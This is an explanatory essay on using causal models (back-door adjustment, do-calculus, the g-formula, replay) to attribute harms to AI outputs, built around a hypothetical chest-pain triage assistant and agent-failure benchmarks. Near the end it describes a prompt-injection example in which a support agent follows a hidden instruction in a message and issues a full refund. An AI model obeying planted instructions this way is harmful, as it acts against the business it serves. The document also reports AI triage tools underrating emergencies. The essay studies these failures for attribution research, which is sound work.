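# Attributing harms to an AI system's own outputs through causal models

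## What it means for an output to cause a harm

Causal attribution means finding out which earlier event, if any, caused a later one. Courts, doctors and accident investigators have long practised it, and statisticians and philosophers have built formal theories of it. It is now also needed for AI systems, when a system answers a question, sends an instruction to another program or takes an action, and somebody wants to know whether that output caused a harm that followed. An output here is anything a system emits that can affect the world, or a warning that it should have given but did not.

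In an invented case, an assistant that runs on a language model answers messages from people with chest pain. It tells some of them to rest at home and others to go to the emergency department. Some users come to serious harm in the days after they write. The assistant had told one of them to rest, and that person's family wants to know whether the advice caused the harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a real dispute of this kind from 2026.

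Chest pain can come from a pulled muscle or a heart attack. A user having a heart attack is in danger before the assistant responds, so if we know only that harm followed the advice, two explanations fit equally well. The advice may have kept the user from treatment that would have helped, or the illness may have run the same course anyway.

Counting more cases does not help by itself. Suppose the developer collects every chest-pain conversation and compares users who were told to go to the emergency department with users who were told to rest at home. The assistant sends people to the emergency department when their messages describe alarming symptoms, so that group contains most of the gravely ill, and more of them may well come to harm. A naive comparison would therefore make "rest at home" look like the safer advice. This happens because the severity of the illness affects both what the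 assistant advises and how the user fares. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes the same problem with a human adviser. If a doctor prefers one of two treatments for the patients he considers sicker, the two groups can fare differently even when the treatments are equally good.

The same comparison of raw figures can also exaggerate the harm the advice did. This would happen if the sickest users wrote the vaguest messages and the assistant answered vague messages with "rest at home".

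### The example as a structural causal model

To get further, an investigator has to write down what depends on what. The usual tool is the structural causal model, which owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of equations that give, for each variable, how its value comes about from its direct causes and from factors nobody observes. The chest-pain example needs three variables. S is the severity of the illness when the user writes, A is the advice (rest or emergency), and H is 1 if the user comes to harm and 0 if not. The equations are:

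- S = U₁
- A = f(S, U₂)
- H = g(S, A, U₃)

U₁ stands for whatever made the user ill. U₂ covers everything besides severity that affects the advice, such as the user's wording and the randomness in how a language model picks its next word. U₃ covers everything else that affects harm, such as the user's general health or distance to a hospital. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) completes the definition with a probability distribution over these unobserved factors. Their values determine every other variable through the equations, so all the randomness in the model comes from the U's.

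The causal graph holds less information than the equations. Under the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow runs from one variable to another exactly when the first appears in the equation for the second. The arrows here are S → A, S → H and A → H. The arrow A → H shows that the advice can make a difference to harm, but not how large the difference is or whether it is for better or worse. Arrows are also direct only relative to the chosen variables. Between the advice and the harm, a user reads a message, makes a decision and rests for some hours, and a finer graph would include the decision as a separate variable.

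Many of the graph's assumptions come from its missing arrows. There is no arrow from A to S, which is a safe assumption because advice cannot change how ill the user already was when writing. The graph also assumes that advice and harm have no hidden common cause, which is far less obvious. Older users might describe their pain differently and also be frailer, in which case age would affect both U₂ and U₃. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, works through a graph of exactly this shape and points out that observational data can neither refute nor corroborate its assumptions. Whoever draws the graph has to defend them on other grounds.

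An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside, regardless of the value its usual causes would have given it. To work out do(A = rest), we replace the equation for A with A = rest and leave the equations for S and H unchanged. This removes the arrow from S to A in the graph. The altered model describes a world in which every user with chest pain gets the advice "rest at home", however severe their illness. Doing the same with A = emergency gives a second world with the same mix of mild and severe illness, so any difference in harm between the two must come from the advice. A randomised trial removes the influence of S on A in practice by assigning treatment by chance, such as with a coin flip, but it would be unethical to run that trial on people who may be having heart attacks.

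### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns how variables are statistically related. One such question is what share of the users whom the assistant told to rest came to harm. This is written P(H = 1 | A = rest), the probability of harm given that advice, and anyone with the logs and a record of outcomes can estimate it.

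The middle level, intervention, concerns what happens if someone acts. An example is the share of users who would come to harm if the assistant told everyone to rest, written P(H = 1 | do(A = rest)). A developer deciding whether to change the assistant needs quantities of this kind.

Counterfactuals, the top level of the causal hierarchy, concern what would have happened otherwise in a case that has already happened. This user was told to rest at home and came to harm, and the counterfactual question is whether the harm would have happened if the advice had been to go to the emergency department. If A is the advice given, H is 1 when the user is harmed and 0 when not, and H(emergency) is the outcome under the other advice, the quantity is P(H(emergency) = 0 | A = rest, H = 1). This is the probability that the user would have avoided harm if told to go to the emergency department, given that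 they were in fact told to rest and were harmed.

Answers at the three levels can differ sharply, even when they all come from one set of equations. Bareinboim and colleagues build a small medical model in which doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. About 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The survival rate among those who take the drug is high largely because many of them are naturally resistant. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it.

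Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data at one level leave questions at higher levels open, even if more data of the same kind are added. Further assumptions can make those questions answerable, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes how the required assumptions grow stricter at each level. Questions about association require only the joint probabilities of the variables, questions about interventions require a graph whose arrows represent causal influence, and counterfactual questions require the equations themselves.

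Attributing a particular past harm to an output is a question at the counterfactual level. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that interventional questions typically look ahead to the effects of an action, while counterfactual questions look back at events that have already occurred. Suppose two users had severe pain, were told to "rest at home", and came to harm. One had a blocked artery that a hospital could have opened in time, while the other's heart was already beyond repair when the message arrived. S, A and H have the same values for both users, but different advice would have prevented harm only to the first. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish these two cases, because it would show only how many users come to harm under each piece of advice. Pearl argues that experiments cannot answer such questions because no one can go back and treat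 the same person differently.

If someone knew the full equations, the calculation would be mechanical. Dawid and Musio set out the steps. One first updates the probabilities of the unobserved factors given what happened (severe pain, advice to rest, harm). One then keeps those factors the same in an imagined world, sets the advice there to "emergency", and solves for H. Keeping the factors the same matters most, because it means that the user in the imagined world has the same arteries and lives just as far from the hospital as the actual user. Dawid and Musio call it unrealistic to suppose that anyone knows the equations and the probabilities, which is plainly true for human bodies.

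### General and single-case causation

Two questions about the assistant are easy to confuse: whether advising people with chest pain to rest raises the risk of harm, and whether that advice caused this user's harm.

Dawid and Musio's main example is a lawsuit that treated general and specific causation separately. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had caused their diabetes. They had to establish general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it caused the diabetes of individual women. The court found that they had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg, though it was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It also held that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation in the two test cases they had picked.

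Philosophers distinguish type causation from token causation. Dawid and Musio prefer the terms "effects of causes" and "causes of effects", and argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for studying effects of causes but indispensable for studying causes of effects. They also point out that attribution in a single case is odd because, unlike in forecasting, the events themselves may all be known. Everyone may agree that the user got the advice and came to harm, and doubt only whether the advice caused the harm. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 judged the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study than the causes of effects", and criticizes later statisticians for mostly ignoring his warning.

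For the assistant, the two answers can differ. Advice to rest may raise the overall risk of harm, even though a particular user would have come to harm without it. The advice may also cause harm to a user by keeping them from treatment, yet leave the overall rate of harm unchanged because it spares as many users a hospital infection as it deprives of treatment.

The single-case question also needs more exact wording. Courts often apply a but-for test, asking whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. As Pearl describes the standard in civil cases, the defendant is to blame if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without that action. The answer then depends heavily on what replaces the advice. The replacement could be "go to the emergency department", "see a doctor tomorrow", or no reply at all, after which the user might have phoned a relative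 or gone to sleep. The harm may depend on the advice in one comparison and not in another. Dawid and Musio find the same ambiguity in the Lipitor case, where one could compare 80 mg with 40 mg, or three years of the drug with two.

Harms from missing warnings are even harder to assess. Dawid and Musio discuss lawsuits in which various states sought to recover the extra health costs caused by tobacco companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The claim makes sense only if one imagines people who live exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Dawid and Musio conclude that no context-free rule determines which facts to carry over into the imagined world. When an assistant fails to mention a danger sign, someone has to make the same kind of choice and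 acknowledge it. The but-for test also gives wrong answers when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. This is one of the difficulties behind the doubts about simple counterfactual analyses reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

### Who asks, and what each can see

An AI system in operation has the current conversation and little else, and it usually has to determine what to do next. If a user writes back in the morning with worse pain, the assistant has to reverse its advice or stand by it. For that choice, predicting what would happen under each option matters more than judging whether last night's message caused the harm. The assistant can judge the severity of the illness only from the user's description, and in most cases it receives no report of the outcome.

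The developer may hold logs of many conversations, together with the model and its settings, and can run that model again on the same message. This puts the developer in an unusually good position to study how the assistant chose its output. Dawid and Musio write that records of a doctor's treatments can support causal conclusions if the analyst knows, or can reasonably assume, how the doctor chose them and has data on the patient characteristics that the doctor used. An assistant chooses its output based on text, and the developer may have kept all of it. But the developer knows almost nothing about what happened to the user afterward, because that information is in hospital files.

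An outside investigator, such as a court, regulator or researcher, often has medical records, witnesses and perhaps a single transcript, but can't see the logs or the model unless the developer hands them over. Outsiders can still test a public system by sending it messages. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions. The researchers gave the tool clinical scenarios and compared its advice on urgency with physicians' decisions. Mount Sinai reports that the tool handled textbook emergencies correctly, but according to NDTV (2026), it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In the causal model, such a test examines the equation for A, which represents how the advice depends on the illness described in a message. Because the emergencies were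 simulated and involved no real patients, the 52% figure does not estimate how often the advice leads to harm or show whether it harmed any particular user.

People disagree about how to establish that an output caused a harm. Some think logs and a causal graph are enough, while others think only re-running the system can show the cause. A third view relies on the causal model of the world that the system itself has learned, and a fourth holds that the evidence has to come from outside the system.

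## The first view: a causal graph and the logs are enough

On this view, investigators can learn what effect an output has without running a trial or rerunning the system. They draw the causal graph, check whether they can use it to compute the effect from the records they have, and if so, compute it. Judea Pearl, Ilya Shpitser and James Robins did much of the work behind the approach.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with farmers who fumigate their fields to kill eelworms. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, a confounder that nobody measured. Pearl shows that investigators can still compute the fumigant's effect on the oat crop from the crop yields, the treatment records and eelworm counts at three points in the season. He also shows that a hidden common cause of the crop and the last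 of those counts would ruin the calculation. An investigator can learn both things from the graph before anyone collects data.

### The chest-pain logs

Suppose the developer of the chest-pain assistant has 10,000 conversations and, unusually, knows what happened to every user. A doctor has read the messages and graded each case as mild or severe.

| | Advice "rest" | Came to harm | Advice "go to hospital" | Came to harm |
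|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (8,000) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| Severe (2,000) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 1,600 | 320 (20%) |
| All (10,000) | 7,600 | 344 (4.5%) | 2,400 | 328 (13.7%) |

"Rest" has twice the harm rate of "go" in mild cases and two and a half times the rate in severe ones. The totals in the bottom row make "rest" look three times as safe as "go" because severity confounds them.

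We need the idea of a blocked path to choose the right comparison. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The example has two paths between the advice A and the harm H. The first, A → H, is the effect we want to measure. The second, A ← S → H, is the source of the confounding.

Under Pearl's rule, whether holding a variable fixed blocks a path depends on how the path's arrows meet at that variable. If they do not meet head to head, holding it fixed blocks the path, so comparing users of equal severity blocks A ← S → H. If they do, as in A → R ← H, the path is already blocked, and holding R fixed opens it. Let R be a complaint to the developer, and suppose people complain either because they were harmed or because the advice was outrageous. A user in the complaints file who was not harmed must then have received outrageous advice, so advice and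 harm are associated in that file even if neither affects the other. Holding fixed a variable that R affects also opens the path.

The back-door criterion builds on this rule. A set of variables Z meets it if no member of Z is an effect of A, and if Z blocks every path from A to H that starts with an arrow into A. When Z qualifies, the effect of the advice is

P(H = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(H = 1 | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z).

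The formula takes the rate of harm after the advice at each level of Z and averages those rates, weighting each by the share of all users at that level. Severity can serve as Z here. For "rest" the formula gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, and for "go" it gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, so the sign of the difference has reversed. If the assistant told everyone to rest, 1,160 of the 10,000 users would come to harm, compared with 480 if it told everyone to go to hospital.

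A second calculation gives the same answer and shows its weak point more clearly. The assistant gave the advice "rest" in only one severe case in five, so each of those cases counts as five. It gave that advice in nine mild cases in ten, so each of those counts as 1/0.9. The 200 harms in severe cases then count as 1,000 and the 144 in mild cases as 160, for a total of 1,160. Most of that total comes from only 400 conversations, the severe cases in which the assistant advised rest.

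These figures are averages over a population. The chance that the advice caused one particular user's harm takes a separate calculation.

### When severity is missing: the front door

If nobody graded the cases, severity is a hidden confounder and the back-door formula is useless. Pearl's front-door criterion sometimes helps. It uses a variable that lies between the output and the harm, which in this example is what the user did, M (stayed at home or went to hospital). The criterion has three conditions:

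- every directed path from A to H goes through M
- no open back-door path connects A and M
- A blocks every back-door path between M and H

The effect is then

P(h | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(h | a′, m) P(a′).

The first factor measures how the advice changes people's actions. The inner sum measures how those actions change harm, adjusted for the advice people received. In Pearl's example, a hidden gene might cause both the craving to smoke and cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect tar directly, we can compute the effect of smoking on cancer without any data on the gene.

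The conditions seem very unlikely to hold for chest pain. A user in agony calls an ambulance whatever the assistant wrote, so severity affects M directly. That creates a back-door path between A and M, and another between M and H that A does not block. The criterion suits cases where the confounder does not directly affect the middle step. This may be true when an assistant issues a command to another program, if the program runs every command it receives and fails only at random.

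### What the do-calculus adds

Many graphs fit neither criterion but still permit an answer. Pearl introduced the do-calculus for these graphs. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) states them roughly as follows, where "separated" means that every path between the two sets of variables is blocked once we hold x and w fixed.

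1. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X. An irrelevant observation can go.
2. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X and out of Z. Setting Z and merely seeing it then come to the same thing.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into X and into those members of Z that do not lead to W. An action without effect can go.

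The back-door formula for the assistant follows from rules 2 and 3. If we delete the arrow out of A, severity (S) separates A from H, so rule 2 lets us replace P(h | do(a), s) with P(h | a, s). If we instead delete the arrow into A, A and S are separated, so rule 3 lets us replace P(s | do(a)) with P(s). Multiplying P(h | a, s) by P(s) and summing over s gives P(h | do(a)).

Pearl conjectured that these rules were sufficient. Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Huang and Valtorta, proved it in 2006, and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) sets out one of the proofs. Completeness means that if no sequence of the rules removes the do(·) from an expression, no equivalent expression in terms of the observed probabilities exists, as *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states. There are then two sets of equations that fit the graph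 and imply the same records, whatever anyone collects, but give different values for the effect. An investigator who learns this can stop analysing and look for another variable to measure.

One limit of the guarantee matters for AI developers. Kivva and colleagues confirm that the rules are complete when the data are one joint table of all the observed variables, but prove that they are incomplete for arbitrary collections of partial tables. Their counterexample has four observed variables and one hidden one. Three tables, each covering a pair of the variables, determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but the rules cannot derive it. Investigators of AI harms are likely to have partial tables, with the developer holding messages and replies and the hospital holding diagnoses. Failing to derive an effect from such tables does not prove that it cannot be computed from them.

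Completeness also covers only questions about interventions. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), which extends the proof to effects within subgroups, notes that completeness does not extend to some counterfactual statements and some effects along particular paths. The guarantee also depends on the graph being correct.

### Why an AI system's logs might be special

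The best argument for the first view is that the usual objection to this kind of analysis, that nobody knows all the confounders, is much weaker for an AI system than for a human. A doctor, for example, acts on things that never reach the file, such as the colour of a patient's face.

A text assistant's reply depends on the context it receives (the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software adds), the model version and its settings, and the random numbers the software uses to pick each word. Suppose the developer logs all three. Severity still affects harm, but it can affect the advice only through the message. With C for the context, the back-door path is A ← C ← S → H, and holding C fixed blocks it, so no doctor has to grade the severity of each case. The same is true of age, fear, money and anything else about the user, because whatever does not get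 into the text cannot influence the reply. The analyst adjusts for the context and the version but not for the random numbers, because they are why comparable users get different advice. Logging the random numbers is still useful for checking that nothing else influenced the reply.

Under these conditions, ordinary use amounts to a randomised experiment in which the probability of treatment varies between groups. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes such an experiment with 20 heart patients, where patients in critical condition have a 75% chance of being randomly assigned a transplant and the others have a 50% chance. Overall, mortality is 1.26 times as high with a transplant as without one. Within each group, though, mortality is the same with and without a transplant, at two in three among the critical patients and one in four among the rest. The chest-pain assistant likewise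 advises rest at random, with a probability of 90% for mild cases and 20% for severe ones. The difference is that each distinct message to the assistant has its own probability of getting that advice.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, are more doubtful. They point out that a person's character shapes what they write, which shapes the chatbot's reply, and conclude that comparing people who received different messages mixes the effect of the message with differences between the people. This is right when the analyst compares across different histories or has only part of the transcript, but it seems too pessimistic when the transcript is complete. Fresh and Shin define the chatbot's policy as a rule that draws the next message from a distribution that depends only on the history. Under that definition, nothing further about the person can affect the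 message once we hold the whole history fixed.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied the idea to a smaller question, whether users leave when a chatbot refuses a request. He studied public logs covering 15 deployed models and used the fact that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt. In one case, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a gangster's speech. It refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who carried on. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, the share of users who wrote again was clearly lower after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

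Adjustment made a large difference in some of them. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar prompts, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. This is the same kind of confounding as in the chest-pain table, and the logs were enough to correct for it. Unlike a heart attack, however, the outcome Kireyev studied, the user's next message, is in the log.

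### The price: positivity

Adjustment compares users who got different advice in the same situation, so such users must exist. This requires positivity, the condition that every output under comparison had some chance of occurring in each kind of situation. Pearl defines identifiability only for distributions in which every combination of the observed values has positive probability, and Kivva and colleagues assume the same.

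The full-context argument makes this condition very hard to meet. It removes confounding by holding the entire text fixed, but Fresh and Shin observe that each conversation's history may be effectively unique in the data, in which case the log contains nobody to compare the user with. The "severe" group in the table had 2,000 members, but a group defined by a message about tightness in the chest since supper, a father who died at 52 and a bus that stops running at ten has only one.

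The natural response is to compare messages that are similar instead of identical. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how rich text can nearly determine the treatment even though the underlying situation allows either treatment. Its remedy is to select a small set of words sufficient to explain the treatment. Kireyev uses an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places similar texts close together, and a score for how risky the prompt is.

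Any such summary brings back part of the problem that full logging solved. If the assistant reacts to the phrase "down my left arm" and the summary omits it, severity has a back-door path again. Kireyev asks how much a feature missing from his summary would have to change the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn his results. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple them, which is fairly reassuring for those six.

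Weighting by probabilities partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need matching texts. If the developer knew the probability of "rest" for each message, they could weight each user by the inverse of that probability, as in the second calculation above, even if every message were unique. Software can log the probability of the exact words the model chose. The probability that the model would give any reply amounting to "rest" is harder to get, and estimating it properly requires running the model again.

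Even known probabilities don't help much when they are close to zero or one. Suppose the developer improves the assistant until it tells only one in a thousand severe cases to rest. Two of the 2,000 severe users would then get that advice, and each would be weighted to represent a thousand users. The estimated harm from "rest" would change by ten percentage points depending on whether one of them had a heart attack. Kireyev had this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated probability of refusal was above 0.9, so he could not get a precise estimate. He remarks that the models whose operators most need an audit can have the logs least able to support one. This is a serious problem for medical advice, because a good assistant should be almost perfectly predictable in an emergency.

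Developers can also remove the variation by setting the sampling temperature to zero. The software then always picks the most likely next word, so in principle the same context always produces the same reply. Even if the log is complete and there is no confounding, there are no different replies to the same context to compare. Advice differs only when the context or the model version differs. Kireyev's method therefore requires a non-zero temperature.

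### Inputs that never reach the log

Logging everything is hard, partly because many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. If the notes mention that a user suffers from panic attacks, the assistant may be more likely to advise rest, and the user's medical history then affects both the advice and the harm. A log that holds only tonight's messages leaves the path through medical history open. Fresh and Shin raise a related worry about systems that carry what they learn from one conversation into the next, or that draw on a shared store of documents, because the rule that produces the replies is then no longer the same for everyone.

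Routing has the same effect. An app may send paying customers to a stronger model, and those customers may also live nearer to good hospitals. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers users who choose their own model. For example, a reader who likes short prose picks a model known for it and then rates the result highly. In programming, the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant people choose and whether its fix works. Jin and Syrgkanis accept that in a system without memory the output depends only on the input, the model and internal randomness, but they still find that raw comparisons of the logs are misleading. They prove that a small randomised experiment, together with a simulator that regenerates outputs, is enough to compare the models. The large log only makes the estimates more precise.

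A model's settings also affect its outputs. One of Kireyev's two sources, WildChat, recorded the sampling temperature for every message, and it was almost always 1.0. The other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, let users change the temperature but did not record what they chose, so differences between users who changed it and users who didn't are a possible confounder. Providers also update models without renaming them, so Kireyev kept to exact versions where the logs allowed it.

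All of these can be fixed in principle. Notes, routing decisions and settings belong in the context, and a developer can close the path by recording them when the system replies. An outside investigator can't close it with only a transcript, which doesn't include those records.

### What exactly was the output?

So far A has had two values, but real replies are paragraphs. The consistency condition requires "the assistant said rest" to be defined precisely enough that the outcomes of users who got that advice show what would happen to others who got it. Suppose the "rest" replies are also shorter and more soothing, and rarely list the signs that should send someone to hospital. The 6.8-point difference between 11.6% and 4.8% then reflects all these features together. A developer who attributes the harm to the word "rest" and changes only that may see no improvement.

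Researchers who study text as a treatment have tried for some years to isolate the effect of a single feature of a text. Fresh and Shin distinguish the effect of a message from the effect of one of its features, and show that randomising messages identifies only the effect of the whole message, because its features come bundled. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, find that naive estimates of a feature's effect are substantially biased, because the same text carries both the treatment and the background that the analyst wants to adjust for. They steer a language model's internal features to produce texts that differ in the target feature, then correct statistically for the background. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also uses a language model to write the texts, such as biographies of political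 candidates with and without a military background. Its analysis uses the model's internal representation of each text, so it requires an open model, and people may have to read the texts to code the feature.

A developer can meet that last requirement because it has access to its own model's internals. But these methods are for designing new experiments, and an old log contains only the bundles of features the assistant happened to produce. The modest course with logs is to report the effect of the whole bundle, as Kireyev does. He treats his result as the effect of a typical refusal from that model, and checks that short and long refusals both drive users away from one version of GPT-4, by 16.6 and 9.6 points respectively. That may be enough for the question of blame, since the family wants to know about the reply the assistant gave, but it is not enough for a claim about a missing warning,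 which concerns a single feature.

### Other users, unreported harms and a wrong graph

The formulas assume that one user's advice does not affect another user's outcome, which is doubtful when hospitals can become crowded. In the logs the assistant sent 2,400 people to hospital. Under do(A = go) it would send 10,000, waiting times would grow, and the rate of harm among severe cases sent there might rise above 20%. The 4.8% figure is therefore reliable for a small change in the advice but doubtful if everyone is told to go. A milder problem arises when the same person appears repeatedly in the logs. In one of Kireyev's logs for GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to increase the share of users who wrote again by 8.2 percentage points. When he compared only different people with one another, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, though neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent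 increase came from users who kept retrying.

Uneven reporting can distort the comparison more. The table assumed that the developer knows how every user fared. Suppose it learns of only 30% of the harms that follow "rest" but 90% of those that follow "go", because people who collapse at home do not write back, while the relatives of people in hospital have time to complain. If the developer counts unreported harms as safe outcomes, the adjusted harm rates become 3.5% for "rest" and 4.3% for "go", and "rest" looks like the better advice again. Adjusting for severity, or for the whole text, does not fix this. Files that contain only complaints are worse still, because they leave out the users who came to no harm and, as with R above, can show an association between advice and harm even when the advice has no effect.

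The first view's causal graph is easier to justify for an AI system than it would be in medicine. To apply the back-door criterion, the analyst has to know what feeds into the output, and an engineer can look that up in the software. The analyst doesn't need to know how the illness develops after the reply.

Users can still introduce a causal arrow that the engineers did not design. Many chat programs let people ask for a fresh reply, and a user who dreads hospitals may keep asking until the assistant says "rest". The reply they act on then depends on their dread, which also affects whether they would seek help. If the log keeps only the final reply, this confounder does not show up in it. Kireyev found similar behaviour in the same GPT-3.5-turbo log, where 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty ones that prompted the model to try again, often successfully.

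### Conversations with several turns

The back-door criterion forbids adjusting for effects of the output. In a long conversation, this rules out most of the transcript, because the user's later messages and the assistant's later replies are both partly effects of the assistant's earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced an assistant's earlier replies with neutral text while keeping the user's messages the same. Later performance improved slightly on average but declined markedly on coding tasks.

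Suppose all 2,000 users with severe cases report back in the morning. Of the 400 who got "rest", 320 feel worse, and 192 of those come to harm. The other 80 do not feel worse, and 8 of them come to harm, for the total of 200 in the table. Of the 1,600 who got "go", 320 feel worse, with 192 harms, and 1,280 do not, with 128 harms, for the table's total of 320. An analyst who adjusts for the morning message finds that the rate of harm is 60% among users who feel worse and 10% among the others, whichever advice they got. The advice appears to have no effect, although "rest" raised the rate of harm from 20% to 50%. It did so by making more people feel worse by morning, and the analyst held that fixed.

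Leaving out the morning message doesn't work if the assistant then gives a second piece of advice. Both that advice and the harm depend on how the user feels, so the message is a confounder for the second output and an effect of the first, and no single adjustment can treat it as both.

Robins found the way out in 1986 with the g-formula, which Pearl's 1995 paper reaches again by another route. The idea is to follow the conversation in order, keep the probability of everything that the user does, and replace only the assistant's choices. With C for the opening context, A₁ and A₂ for the two pieces of advice and L for the morning message,

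P(h | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_c Σ_l P(h | c, a₁, l, a₂) P(l | c, a₁) P(c).

The middle factor weights each possible morning message by how likely it is after the first advice, whereas ordinary adjustment would use how common it is overall. If we leave out the second advice for now, the severe cases give 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% for "rest" and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% for "go", so the effect of the first advice reappears.

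The g-formula gives the causal effect only if each output is free of confounding given everything that came before it. By the full-context argument, this condition holds at every turn, provided the log includes the whole history. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their method to single replies because, over several rounds, the output keeps depending on the user in ways that the opening context does not capture.

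But positivity becomes much harder to satisfy. If an assistant has a one-in-five chance of saying "rest" at each turn, the chance that it says so five times running is one in 3,125, and the log must contain such runs for each kind of user. Fresh and Shin suggest that researchers randomise the message at selected turns, which guarantees that the message varies there and that its probability is known. The result then holds only for conversations that reach those turns. With chest pain, a developer could randomise the message only where doctors disagree about what to advise.

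## The second view: only re-running the system shows the cause

On the second view, nobody has shown what caused an AI system's failure until they have restored a recorded run to an earlier step, changed something there and let the system continue. Engineers call this replay. An analyst working from logs can compare only the replies the assistant gave, but a developer who still has the model can use replay to produce others.

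Most of the work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, calling other programs and reading the results. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) turn the view into a reporting standard. Under their standard, anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should restore the agent to that point, change only that thing, and let the agent continue. They would also accept a method that doesn't rerun the agent, provided someone has validated it against cases where interventions established the cause. They argue that a reader can see from a finished transcript what accompanied the failure, but not which part of it the failure depended on.

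### Judging by reading the transcript

To explain a failed run, a person or a language model usually reads it and names the step that went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well language models do this on failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in each run. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

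Scores have since risen. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the best published step scores as 28% on the hand-crafted part of Who&When and 52% on its algorithm-generated part. *AgenTracer* trained a small model for the task that beat much larger general models on the same benchmark by up to 18.18%. On the longer runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), strong models still rarely find the exact step.

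Newer benchmarks also rely less on annotators' opinions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collects 220 failures with complete traces from three systems that other researchers can run. Each of the 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* was produced by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error, so the step where the failure began is known.

A rising score doesn't necessarily mean that models have got better at finding causes, because the labels follow patterns that a model can exploit without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif show this with simulated airline and retail customer service, where the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. They replayed each failed run to find the earliest change to the database after which success was impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a change. In the rest, the agent gave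 up while it could still have succeeded. By convention, the label for these failures goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run.

Agents mostly gave up in three parts of their data, so always guessing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time there, and every method they tested on those parts did worse. The same guess was right only 15% of the time where more of the failures came from harmful changes, and 12% of the time on the hand-crafted part of Who&When. Among failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, guessing the last step did little better than chance.

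When an assistant fails to mention a danger sign, no single step makes the failure inevitable, because the assistant could still mention the sign in its next message. An annotator who has to pick one step will pick it by convention.

### Causal Agent Replay

Several tools now look for causes by replay, including Audita, which uses replay to certify its findings. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts explicitly from a structural causal model. Its example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command did the damage, but it followed mechanically from the decision one step earlier.

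Shah writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

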